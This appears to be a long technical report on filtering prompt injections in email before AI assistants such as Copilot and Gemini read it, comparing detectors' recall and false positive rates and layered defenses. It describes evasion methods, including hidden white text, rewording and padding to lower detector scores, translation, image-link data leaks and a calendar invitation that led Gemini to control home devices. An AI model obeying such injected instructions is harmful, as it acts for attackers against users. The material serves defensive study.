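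Retraining requires labelled examples, which are expensive if people have to label them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes retraining a detector on its own verdicts. That detector is for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules. For injected instructions, this approach could reinforce mistakes. The attacks that evaded Biswas's three classifiers had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, so the classifiers would have labelled them as clean with high confidence. If people checked only the uncertain cases, they would miss these attacks too.

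Another response is to combine detectors that work in different ways. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight published defenses against indirect injection, each more than half the time. The paper argues that improving one method brings diminishing returns, while an attacker facing several independent methods has to evade them all at once.

LLMail-Inject supports this argument. On first-phase attacks, Microsoft's original text classifier had a recall of 60.4% and TaskTracker with Phi-3 had 76.1%. If their misses were independent, the share of attacks caught by at least one would be:

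1 − (0.396 × 0.239) = 90.5%

The measured figure was 89.0%, so the two detectors mostly made different mistakes. Adding an LLM judge and a second version of TaskTracker brought recall to 99.8%, but the judge alone reached 99.4%. False alarms can add up in the same way, because a clean email has to pass every detector.

The combination faces a stricter test when people are trying to beat it. In one first-phase scenario, the attack had to make GPT-4o-mini send out a profit forecast from another email. Of the teams that tried, 60% eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defenses together. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defenses when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defenses by then, including the assistant's instructions, so that result can't be attributed to the combination of detectors alone.

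Keeping a detector's weights and threshold secret also helps against attacks like the word padding that Hashmi and colleagues tested. But an attacker who buys the filter can learn from its verdicts without knowing either. Vendors could make this harder by hiding scores from customers, varying the threshold from one customer to another, and looking for accounts that receive many near-identical test messages. A secret threshold does little against attacks that already score near zero, because they would pass at almost any setting.

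Even an imperfect detector can make attacks take more effort. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 attempts before their first success against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. The numbers varied enormously between teams, and failed attempts carried no penalty. A real attacker without a purchased copy of the detector would get no feedback from a quarantined email and might lose the sending account.

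Evading a detector can also weaken the attack. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 19% of the attacks that detectors caught made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injected instructions and kept the version that each detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard 2 then missed 98.9% of them, up from 59.3%, but the share that worked on the target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. Translation can also weaken attacks. When Shi and colleagues translated attacks on Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, success rates fell for 74% of them.

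Automation lowers these costs. Shi and colleagues could build a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. Hundreds of attempts by hand might not be worthwhile for Harlow's £480 invoice, but they could be for the $88,000 invoices in the campaign that Sublime found. An attacker who finds a version that works can also send it to other organisations with the same filter until the vendor recognises it and updates the detector.

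## False positives on legitimate mail

Because almost all mail is legitimate, a detector with even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than catches.

### From error rate to precision

Suppose that *N* messages arrive and that a share *p* of them, called the prevalence, carry an injected instruction. A detector with recall *r* flags *r* × *p* × *N* attacks. If its false positive rate is *f*, it also flags *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N* legitimate messages. Dividing the flagged attacks by all flagged messages gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

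precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

As an illustration, take a company that receives one million messages a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector has a recall of 90%, so it catches 9 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | False alarms per attack caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% |
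| 0.1% | 1,000 | 111 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 0.0004% (1 in 250,000) | 4 | 0.4 | 69% |

The last row is Microsoft's target for ordinary spam filtering. A detector with a 0.01% false positive rate would wrongly block 25 times as many messages as that target allows.

Whether automatic quarantine is tolerable also depends on how long the flagged mail takes to check. If an administrator needs two minutes per message, checking a day's false positives would take 333 hours at a rate of 1%, more than three hours at 0.01% and 20 minutes at 0.001%. A rate of 1% would be unworkable, while 0.01% might be bearable if somebody reviewed the quarantine throughout the day. For this company, 0.001% seems a reasonable upper limit.

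More attacks would improve precision without any change to the detector. With 1,000 attacks a day and a false positive rate of 0.01%, precision would be about 90%. The company would still lose 100 legitimate messages, but the detector would stop many more attacks.

Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for the best detector they trained. Its precision was 89% when one text in ten was an attack, but 7% when one in a thousand was. Attacks in the illustrative company are 100 times rarer than that.

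This is why Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that a usable detector needs an extremely low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, the best of the earlier detectors they tested, caught 9.4%. They trained their detector on a separate part of the same benchmark, which probably helped it. Even with their detector, the illustrative company would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch six or seven attacks.

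### Legitimate mail that resembles an attack

Abdelnabi and colleagues give "please send the report" and "can you forward this" as examples of the instructions in ordinary office email, and forwarding a message is exactly what the $88,000 invoice campaign asked assistants to do. Other legitimate mail has even more in common with an attack:

- IT departments tell staff to run a script, install a tool or disregard an earlier notice.
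- Security newsletters quote injected instructions to explain how they work.
- Colleagues who work with AI discuss prompts by email, and sometimes paste in a whole prompt for others to use.
- Marketing and billing software often puts a line of hidden text at the top of an email so that the mail app will show it as a preview next to the subject.

Harlow Paper's billing software might put a request for payment by Friday in that preview line. A genuine £480 invoice would then contain a hidden instruction.

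Shire and Kim found that a simple word-frequency classifier had learned to associate words such as "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines" with attacks, though all of them could easily appear in a staff memo. The classifier gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. It also wrongly flagged 25.2% of texts from the European Court of Human Rights but no medical texts, so the same product could flag far more legitimate mail at a law firm than at a clinic.

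Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a detector should consider whom an instruction addresses, whether it fits the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action. Of these, a gateway can check only whom the instruction addresses. This check would clear Harlow's preview line, which addresses the clerk, but not a supplier's harmless request for AI tools to quote an invoice number. An attacker could also try to evade it by leaving the addressee vague.

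### The test on 1,000 Enron emails

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors from the LLMail-Inject challenge on 1,000 randomly chosen Enron emails. They kept the challenge's settings, which they had tuned on short texts and synthetic emails to hold each detector's false positive rate below 5%.

| Detector | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 4.0% |
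| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 5.0% |
| At least one of them | 10.0% |

The results for the two versions of TaskTracker and the judge are too close to rank with confidence on 1,000 emails. Any of the three would flag at least 40,000 legitimate messages a day at the illustrative company. The judge had flagged none of the challenge's harmless synthetic emails, so a test on those alone would have missed the problem. Enron's emails are much longer than the synthetic ones and contain forwarded threads, signatures and inline replies.

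If the detectors' errors were independent, at least one detector would flag this share of the emails:

1 − (1.000 × 0.960 × 0.943 × 0.950) = 14.0%

The measured 10.0% is lower because more than one detector flagged some of the same legitimate emails. It is still twice the rate of the judge alone, and the researchers consider it too high for real use without further calibration. The combination also barely improved on the judge's recall.

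The text classifier flagged none of 1,000 legitimate emails, which is encouraging, but by the 3 / *n* rule its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day in the illustrative company. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 legitimate emails without an error. This classifier also had the lowest recall of the detectors in the challenge.

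The Enron emails date from around 2000, so they include no newsletters about prompt injection or discussions of AI assistants. A modern mailbox might produce more false alarms. Newer test sets contain little real mail. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for AI agents that browse the web, and only 173 of its 2,707 harmless texts were emails or text messages. A detector that flagged none of those 173 could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.7%.

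Long emails may cause further false positives. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false positive rates on long texts for several detectors, including TaskTracker. The paper promotes a competing detector, but two of the detectors it criticises, DataSentinel and Attention Tracker, also raised many false alarms on the long email threads in LongPIBench. TaskTracker's 4.0% false positive rate on individual Enron emails may not hold for a thread with 20 replies.

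### NotInject and trigger words

Researchers have known since 2024 that injection detectors react to particular words. Li and Liu introduced NotInject in *InjecGuard* (2024) to measure this. They compared how often words occurred in attacks and in harmless prompts, and kept those much more typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini used these trigger words to write 339 harmless texts, which people then checked. A third of the texts contained one trigger word, a third contained two, and a third contained three.

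All four open-source detectors in the study flagged at least 40% of these harmless texts. ProtectAI's detector, for example, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Its attention was concentrated on the word "ignore", so it had learned to treat that word as a sign of an attack. Two other products, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, rarely made this mistake but missed more attacks.

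To reduce false positives, Li and Liu fed a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 harmless texts from combinations of those tokens and added the texts to the training data. The resulting detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject.

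Some newer models do far better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested models that screen for unsafe content in general. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 texts. Another, Granite, flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. A model that rarely flags injections can get a perfect score on this test, so the result means little without the model's recall. Shire and Kim found that two broad safety models, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, caught only 37% and 42% of attacks.

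Training a detector on part of NotInject also reduces false positives on the rest of it. Hashmi and colleagues cut them from 65.2% to 0.6% this way. When they left NotInject out of their full detector's training data and used it only to set the strict threshold, mean F1 fell from 0.451 to 0.038. The detector was then almost useless, and it still flagged 6 of 113 harmless texts.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how many attacks detectors catch when the false positive rate must stay low. They trained their own detectors on only 694 texts and tested LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses ProtectAI's classifier. One test combined NotInject with 339 attacks, and the other used 3,986 prompts from a standard collection, half of them attacks. The table gives recall at two false positive rates.

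| Detector | NotInject test, 1% | NotInject test, 5% | Standard test, 1% | Standard test, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.2% | 54.5% | 3.8% | 15.5% |
| DeBERTa | 35.2% | 60.0% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa with written rules | 27.9% | 44.5% | 11.8% | 30.5% |
| LLM Guard | 0.0% | 0.3% | over 11.8% | 33.3% |

LLM Guard performed very poorly on NotInject, despite being among the best detectors on the standard test. The researchers' own detectors caught even fewer attacks on the standard test at a 1% false positive rate, so trigger words can't be the only difficulty. Larger training sets might help, since Jacob and colleagues caught a much larger share of attacks on their own benchmark at a 0.1% false positive rate.

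A low overall error rate can also hide poor performance at the low false positive rates that matter. The word-frequency classifier had the best balance of precision and recall on the NotInject test at its normal threshold, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That rate is a thousand times the limit suggested above for automatic quarantine. One false alarm among the test's 339 harmless texts is a rate of 0.3%, so the test is too small to show that a detector meets that limit.

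### Why a higher threshold is not enough

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, includes 1,472 hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks. The researchers took 872 from public collections of prompts, selecting those about topics such as security and system prompts, and wrote the other 600 for the benchmark. A second person judged 200 of the texts without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them in 199 cases about whether the text was harmless.

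The study's best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in it. On hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks, it flagged 31.4% of those from public collections and 48.1% of those written for the benchmark. A simple list of written rules caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 22.9% of the hard negatives.

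In one training run, 32.1% of the hard negatives scored 0.9 or higher, 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower, and few scored in between. The false alarms had scores like those of real attacks, so raising the threshold enough to clear them would also let many attacks through.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range for three detectors. No threshold for any of them kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on ordinary data while flagging at most 10% of the hard negatives from public collections. DeBERTa's lowest false positive rate on the hard negatives at that F1 level was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs. Rescaling the scores to make them more accurate as probabilities didn't help, because it left the texts ranked in the same order.

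The researchers then retrained DeBERTa with 419 extra hard negatives like the ones they had written. False positives fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the hard negatives they had written, but barely changed on those from public collections, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Using fewer extra examples made no clear difference to the rate on the public collections. The 0.6% rate on NotInject may also depend on test examples resembling the training data. Shire and Kim did not try training on hard negatives from the public collections, so more realistic examples might still work.

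Both the subject and the form of a text affected how often it was flagged. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public hard negatives that contained an explicit command, such as to run a script, and 24.7% of the others. IT departments send many emails that contain such commands.

These percentages don't predict how many legitimate emails a filter would block, because the texts are prompts that the researchers chose for their difficulty. The effect on a company depends on how much of its mail is similar. If 1% of the illustrative company's mail resembled the public hard negatives, and the detector made no mistakes on anything else, it would still wrongly flag 0.3% of all mail, or about 3,100 messages a day. The detector would stay within one false positive per 100,000 messages only if such mail were rarer than about one message in 31,000. A security company or an AI developer probably receives far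 more of it than that.

### What to do with a flagged message

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with the message. Shire and Kim point out that a block at the gateway is final, whereas a user can sometimes reword a request that a model refuses. Harlow can't reword its invoice because it doesn't know the filter blocked it.

| Response | If the message is legitimate | If the message is an attack |
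|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The sender and recipient wait until somebody releases it | Neither the recipient nor the assistant sees it |
| Junk folder | The recipient has to look for it | The assistant may still read it if it has access to that folder |
| Warning label | The recipient sees a needless warning | The assistant still reads the instruction |
| Removing the suspect text | The message may lose something important | Any part that the detector overlooked remains |
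| Withholding the message from the assistant | It is missing from the summary | The recipient still sees any fraud aimed at people |

Quarantine gives the most protection, but its errors do the most harm. Under Microsoft's default policy, only administrators can see the quarantined message, so the clerk can't correct a mistake. Harlow waits for its £480, the clerk may have to deal with a reminder for a bill they never received, and an administrator has to find the message among the real attacks. These problems have little direct effect on the vendor that chose the threshold. A false alarm does almost no harm if the message was spam anyway, as in the Gemini study's test on spam.

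The junk folder lets the clerk correct the mistake, but the clerk has to judge a message whose danger may be invisible. A mistaken warning label does less harm, but labels mainly help with attacks on people. An assistant might take the warning into account, but it would read it in the same stream of text as the injected instruction. People also tend to stop noticing warnings that are usually wrong, and at a false positive rate of 0.01% the illustrative company would see 11 needless labels for every useful one.

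Removing suspect text works best when the text is hidden. The clerk would lose nothing visible from Harlow's invoice except perhaps the preview line, although a screen reader user might lose a useful image description. If the text is visible, the filter could delete a payment deadline or a sentence of a contract, and the recipient might never know. Changing the body can also cause later checks of the sender's DKIM signature to fail. An organisation that removes text would need to keep the original message and mark where text was removed.

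Withholding the message from the assistant addresses the danger specific to injected instructions. The clerk can still read and pay a legitimate bill, and the main drawback is that the summary omits it. A clerk who relies on the summary could miss the bill entirely, so the assistant should say that it left a message out. This approach requires the assistant to follow the filter's verdict, and it leaves the rest of the email to the ordinary fraud checks.

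The number of false alarms per catch gives a rough way to compare these costs. If each wrongly quarantined message costs the company £20 in delay and staff time, quarantine at a false positive rate of 0.01% pays for itself when the average attack caught would otherwise have cost more than about £220. At 1%, the figure is about £22,000. If withholding a message from the assistant costs only 20p, these figures fall to about £2.20 and £220. A company could then accept a much lower threshold and catch more attacks.

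The average cost of an attack includes attacks that would have failed, so an $88,000 invoice doesn't by itself justify 1,111 false alarms. A missed attack may also harm different people than a false alarm does. The company may lose money, but if an assistant leaks a mailbox's contents, the harm can fall on customers and colleagues who had no say in the threshold.

A company could set separate thresholds for reviewing and blocking mail, as Hashmi and colleagues did. Akinrele and Gowda discuss a related design in which a detector passes uncertain cases to a person or a more expensive model. Both designs work best when the detector's mistakes get mid-range scores. Many of the false alarms in PIDS-Bench scored above 0.9, so they would be blocked without review.

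It would therefore be safer to quarantine a message only when it has both a high score and other evidence against it, such as a new sender or deliberately disguised text. A flagged message without such evidence could go to the recipient but not to the assistant. The clerk would then still get a genuine Harlow invoice that happened to trigger the detector. If an attacker had stolen the bookkeeper's account, the clerk would also see the false bank details, but the assistant would not tell the clerk that the bill was urgent.

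## Screening at delivery and screening when the assistant reads

A company needs a control that runs when the assistant retrieves mail if it wants to let the clerk read a flagged email but keep it from the assistant. Retrieval happens long after the gateway has processed the message, and a check at that point can use different information.

### What is known at each point

When Harlow Paper's invoice arrives, a gateway has the address of the connecting server, the authentication results and the sender's history. Its vendor can also compare the invoice with mail to other customers. If forty companies receive the same hidden sentence within an hour, the vendor can detect the repetition, while a check confined to the clerk's mailbox would find only one odd invoice.

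A check at reading time runs when the assistant fetches the invoice to answer a question, perhaps months after delivery. It can use the question, anything else the assistant fetched and, if it runs late enough, the assistant's proposed answer or action.

| | Check at delivery | Check at reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and route | Full details of the connection | Only what the mailbox service stored |
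| Similar mail to other companies | Available to the vendor | Usually unavailable |
| The user's request | Unavailable | Available |
| Other material the assistant fetched | Unavailable | Available |
| The proposed action | Unavailable | Available |
| Version of the detector | The one running on the day of delivery | The one running on the day of reading |
| Assistants protected | All those connected to the mailbox | Only the one with the check |

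Many companies have more than one assistant. The clerk might use Copilot while a colleague connects a different assistant to the same accounts mailbox, and the bookkeeping software might read invoices with its own model. A check at delivery protects all three, but a check inside Copilot protects only Copilot.

### One sentence, two requests

The gateway has to assess Harlow's hidden sentence before the clerk has asked anything, although the sentence's effect depends on the question. It wouldn't affect the answer if the clerk asked for the invoice number, but it could move a £480 stationery bill ahead of a tax payment if the clerk asked which bills to pay first.

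The difference is greater for actions. Suppose the invoice says, in plain view, "Please forward this to your finance director." If the clerk has told the assistant to send new bills to whoever approves them, forwarding the email is part of the task. If the clerk only wanted a summary, an assistant that forwards the email is following a stranger's instruction. A check that compares the clerk's request with the proposed action can allow the forwarding in the first case and block it in the second, without deciding whether the sentence is malicious. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0, the classifier that made this comparison held up better than the other three detectors when attackers adapted.

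The comparison works less well when the request is vague, since almost any forwarding could fit "Deal with this morning's mail." The comparison also does little against a slanted answer, because a list of bills with Harlow's at the top matches the clerk's request whether or not the hidden sentence put Harlow's first. To catch the slant, the check would have to trace the word "urgent" back to the white text.

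Some assistants also work without a fresh request from the user. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* describes a feature that rates each email's priority as it arrives and gives a reason. This is the kind of judgement that Harlow's sentence tries to influence. Microsoft is retiring the feature by the end of March 2027, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages*, but TechRepublic mentions users who have their own agents acknowledge, sort and prioritise mail on arrival. When an agent follows standing instructions like these, a check at reading time has little more information about what the user wants than the gateway has.

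### Google's checks around Gemini

Google screens the same mail several times. Gmail's ordinary filters come first, and Google says they block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Like Proofpoint's figure, this one doesn't show how many injected instructions the filters stop. When a user asks Gemini about their mail or files, separate classifiers look for malicious instructions in what Gemini has retrieved. If they find none, Gemini answers as usual. If they flag some of the items, Gemini leaves those out, and if they flag all of them, it gives no answer.

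The user gets a warning in these cases. According to a Google help page, Gemini may decline to summarise a group of emails because one of them is malicious. A false alarm on Harlow's genuine invoice could therefore leave the clerk without a summary of the whole morning's mail.

Content that passes the classifiers goes to the model surrounded by reminders to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content. Google then checks the output. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, because an attacker can have the assistant add private data to an image's address, and loading the image would send that data to the attacker's server. Gemini also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious links with a removal notice.

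A link check at this stage can examine links that the assistant composed itself, which a gateway can't, but it may not recognise malicious ones. In a demonstration that Immersive published a month after Google described the link check, Gemini still gave the user the link, perhaps because Safe Browsing had no record of the address.

Gemini asks the user to confirm risky actions. In Google's example, a user tells it to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it has found before deleting anything. Confirmation would not help with Harlow's sentence, since calling a bill urgent is not an action.

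Google also keeps updating these defenses. According to Gavish, the company catalogues attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers it pays for findings, and public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, and a tool called Simula generates variants of it. Google trains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests the classifiers on others. It also uses the variants to rewrite the instructions for its LLM-based checks. Retraining takes time, so engineers can first block a specific attack with a written pattern.

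Google measures an improvement by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with the new defense on and then off. This is the right comparison, but Gavish reports no success rates. The test variants are also derived from the same attacks as the training variants. Liu's results with ready-made detectors suggest that detectors can score much better on such familiar material than on unfamiliar text.

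### Copilot's layers

According to Microsoft's documentation, classifiers detect and block injections at several layers of Copilot. In a broader account of its methods, Microsoft distinguishes defenses that make an attack less likely to succeed from those that rule out a particular outcome. It prefers the second kind, but says that detecting every injection with certainty is an unsolved research problem.

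Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, makes attacks less likely to succeed by marking outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The software can put a random marker before and after an email, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the email in a form the model can read. In each case, the model's standing instructions tell it not to obey anything in the marked text.

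Microsoft assumes that some injections will get through and tries to limit the damage. It blocks known ways of leaking data, such as images and certain links, and lets companies restrict which files Copilot can use. It also leaves some steps to the user, such as sending a reply that Copilot in Outlook has drafted.

According to a Microsoft support page, Copilot can also move and delete emails, mark them as junk or not junk, and create inbox rules on command. If an injected instruction triggered one of these commands, the effect could outlast the conversation, since an inbox rule goes on sorting mail until somebody notices it.

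Checks made when the assistant reads an email can fail, just as gateways can. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports a flaw that let an attacker steal confidential data through Copilot by sending a single email.

### Keeping all outside mail from Copilot

Microsoft also offers a much blunter control, a rule that administrators can set to stop Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation. Microsoft began a public preview in June 2026 and has since postponed general availability from January to June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). The rule is off by default. According to a Microsoft roadmap entry, it also applies to custom agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Copilot.

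According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own list of domains and never inspects the email's body. If the domain isn't on the list, Copilot can't summarise, cite or draw on the email, though the user can still open it.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also covers mail that arrived before the administrator switched it on, so a user who asks the same question before and after the change may get different answers. It also causes a problem for companies that run several linked Microsoft 365 organisations, because it treats mail between them as external.

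The rule works equally well whether Harlow's invoice comes from the throwaway domain or the bookkeeper's stolen account, which can't be guaranteed with any detector described so far. As a detector of injected instructions in outside mail, it would have a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%. An accounts clerk, who works mostly from suppliers' emails, would lose most of the benefit of having an assistant. A chief executive might accept the loss, since an attacker could reach far more through the executive's account. Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* shows that administrators can apply the rule to chosen users only, and that Copilot notifies those users when it has withheld something.

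### Text that bypasses the delivery check

A delivery check examines a message once, as it arrives, but an assistant can draw on years of stored mail and a lot of content that was never email. The external-mail rule closes some of the resulting gaps.

| How the text reaches Copilot | Check at delivery | External-mail rule |
|---|---|---|
| New email from outside | Examines it | Excludes it |
| Outside email from before the detector existed | Misses it, unless the vendor scans stored mail | Excludes it |
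| Outside email in an archive mailbox | Misses it if it arrived before the detector | Failed to exclude it in one test |
| Email from a colleague's stolen account | Misses it if the check is at the gateway | Allows it |
| Outside email that a colleague forwards | Examines the original | Probably allows it |
| Outside email to a shared mailbox | Defender's detector requires a Plan 2 licence | Microsoft's documentation doesn't say |
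| Shared document, chat message or web page | Misses it | Allows it |

Office 365 for IT Pros found that Copilot could use mail in archive mailboxes even with the rule in place. The entry on forwarded mail is an inference from how the rule works. If the clerk's manager forwards Harlow's invoice with the note "please pay," the sender's domain is the company's own, so the rule probably would not exclude the text underneath.

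Shared mailboxes without that licence have become a bigger gap. Microsoft said in its February 2026 FAQ that Copilot in Outlook did not work in them, but it says on a newer page that Copilot Chat now does.

Documents can carry outside text past both controls. If the clerk saves Harlow's PDF to the company's SharePoint site, Copilot will treat it as an internal file. It would then treat an instruction in the PDF as more trustworthy than the email the PDF came with.

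*Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026) recounts an attack by Ben Nassi and colleagues that used hidden text in a calendar invitation. When a user asked Gemini about the day's schedule, the text led it to operate the lights, curtains and heating in a home. Google had protected the user's data but had overlooked the household devices. A check on the proposed action could have caught this, because reading out a calendar doesn't require controlling those devices.

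Classifiers that run when the assistant reads can in principle cover every route in the table, since they examine whatever it retrieves, but only if the assistant's maker connects them to every source. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes a similar failure in a related control. Companies had told Copilot not to use emails labeled confidential, but a coding error let it keep using those in the Drafts and Sent Items folders. Office 365 for IT Pros describes Defender's delivery check and the external-mail rule as useful together because they act at different stages.

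### Whether assistants read junk mail

If a filter sends the throwaway-domain version of the invoice to the junk folder, the clerk will probably never see it. The assistant might still see it, depending on the product, and the companies' public documentation doesn't make clear whether it does.

Quarantine is the simpler case, because an assistant with the clerk's access has nothing to retrieve unless somebody releases the message.

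Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* refers to finding information in emails "sent to your inbox" and doesn't mention spam. The rules for other companies' assistants are clearer. Google's *Method*, a reference page for software that connects to Gmail, describes a setting that adds spam and deleted mail to a list of messages. De Mello, of the email software company Nylas, explains that this setting is off by default. A connected assistant that lists mail in the usual way therefore won't see messages Gmail has marked as spam, unless its developer has chosen to include them.

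Microsoft's equivalent seems to do the opposite. Its interface returns all the messages in a mailbox, explicitly including deleted items. Microsoft doesn't mention the junk folder in the description, but "all" suggests that junk is included unless a developer filters it out.

The evidence on Copilot itself is old and informal. mike_lenart_ma (2024) asked on Microsoft's forum, *Does CoPilot 365 read "blocked" emails, spam, etc.?*, and another user tried it. Copilot could summarise an item in the junk folder but couldn't draft a reply until the user moved the item elsewhere. The test covered one mailbox in February 2024, and Copilot has changed a great deal since. The test also doesn't show whether Copilot would include junk if asked only to summarise the morning's mail.

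An administrator can check in a few minutes whether a particular assistant reads the junk folder by putting a harmless email with an unusual word there and asking the assistant about that word. If the assistant finds it, a spam verdict protects the clerk but not the assistant, and only quarantine protects both. Defender avoids this problem for the injections it detects by quarantining them, but not for an injection that it classifies as ordinary spam.

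### Lidzborski's case against relying on filters

Nicolas Lidzborski of Google argued in a conference talk on March 4, 2026, that filtering is a cat-and-mouse game that defenders lose. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, a summary based on the talk's transcript and slides, reports his argument that attacks like SQL injection have to exploit a rigid grammar, which software can check. But a language model responds to meaning, so an attacker can use persuasion or role play, which no rule of grammar separates from ordinary prose. Like David C, he adds that the model doesn't separate instructions from data.

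He then says that encodings can get past written patterns, synonyms and less common languages can get past trained classifiers, images and audio can get past filters that read only text, and instructions addressed to an LLM judge can get past the judge. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, a companion page to the talk, adds that attackers can change a campaign faster than defenders can update their signatures and models.

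Most of this fits the test results on attackers who adapt. The point about encodings is weaker against a filter that normalises text first, as Defender does. One success is enough for the attacker only if no other safeguard prevents the model from causing damage, and Lidzborski wants such safeguards in place.

Lidzborski's design has four layers, the first of which reduces the risk in what the model receives. Software strips out hidden text, so the model gets only what the user can see. It also withholds anything that existing filters have already classified as spam or phishing, because Lidzborski sees no reason to show a model content known to be bad. This layer would remove Harlow's white sentence without any detector having to recognise it as an instruction.

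The second layer marks outside text and trains the model to ignore commands in it. Lidzborski calls this "absolutely not perfect." The third layer is ordinary code that tracks what the assistant has read and limits what it can do next. For example, once the assistant has opened a user's files, the code can stop it from fetching anything from outside addresses. The companion page names a framework, Conseca, that writes such limits for each task in a form a person can check. The fourth layer cleans the output. It includes the checks on images and links that Google had described earlier, and it also removes any link the model produced without a basis in its input. That might have stopped Immersive's link, which was not written out anywhere in the email.

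Important actions also need a person's approval, but Lidzborski expects people to stop paying attention and become "approval bots." He recommends repeating every test attack many times, because the same attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth.

### What a cheap first layer adds

Lidzborski argues against depending on filters, though his own first layer uses their verdicts. The spam filter has already scanned each email, so using its verdict takes almost no extra computation. A check at reading time can take more. If the clerk asks 20 questions a day and the assistant fetches 30 emails for each, the check has to run 600 times unless it stores its results, even if only 100 new emails arrived that day.

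How many more attacks the first layer stops depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. Suppose a delivery check stops 60% of injected instructions and a reading-time check catches 80% of those it is given. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that reaches the model is:

0.4 × 0.2 = 8%

If the delivery check stops only attacks that the reading-time classifier would have caught anyway, the share is 20%, the same as with no delivery check. The real figure is probably in between. A gateway relies heavily on the sender and the links, while a reading-time classifier examines the wording, so each should catch some attacks that the other misses. The campaigns found in 2026 were mostly fraud or phishing with an instruction added, the kind of attack against which a gateway helps most. When the attack comes from the bookkeeper's stolen account, the gateway can also use only the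 wording, so the figure moves back towards 20%.

A delivery check can also help without blocking anything. Lidzborski proposes attaching each item's source and injection score to it and keeping them there for as long as the assistant is using it. The Harlow invoice, which scored 0.6 against a threshold of 0.7, passes the gateway, and its score normally has no further effect. If the score stayed attached to the email, the assistant could still summarise the invoice but could not send mail until the clerk started a new task. A false alarm would then only briefly inconvenience the clerk, so the company could act on much lower scores. The gateway's vendor and the assistant's maker would have to agree on what the score means. This is easier for Google and Microsoft, which each run both the mailbox and the assistant, than for a company that buys the two separately.

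## What two decades of spam filtering suggest

Early statistical spam filters judged an email by its words, as the injected-instruction detectors that need the least compute do now. Spammers learned to manipulate the word scores, and mail providers came to rely more on who sent an email, how many copies they sent and what users reported. This history suggests that filters could catch injected instructions sent in bulk, but are much less likely to catch one sent to a single clerk.

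### Scoring an email by its words

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that content was the spammer's weak point. Spammers can get around other barriers but still have to deliver a sales pitch, so software that recognises the pitch can stop them. Graham had spent six months writing rules for individual features of spam. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives, but stricter rules meant to catch the last few percent blocked more legitimate mail.

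Graham then had software count the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, it estimated the probability *p* that an email containing the word is spam:

*p* = (*b* / *B*) / (2*g* / *G* + *b* / *B*)

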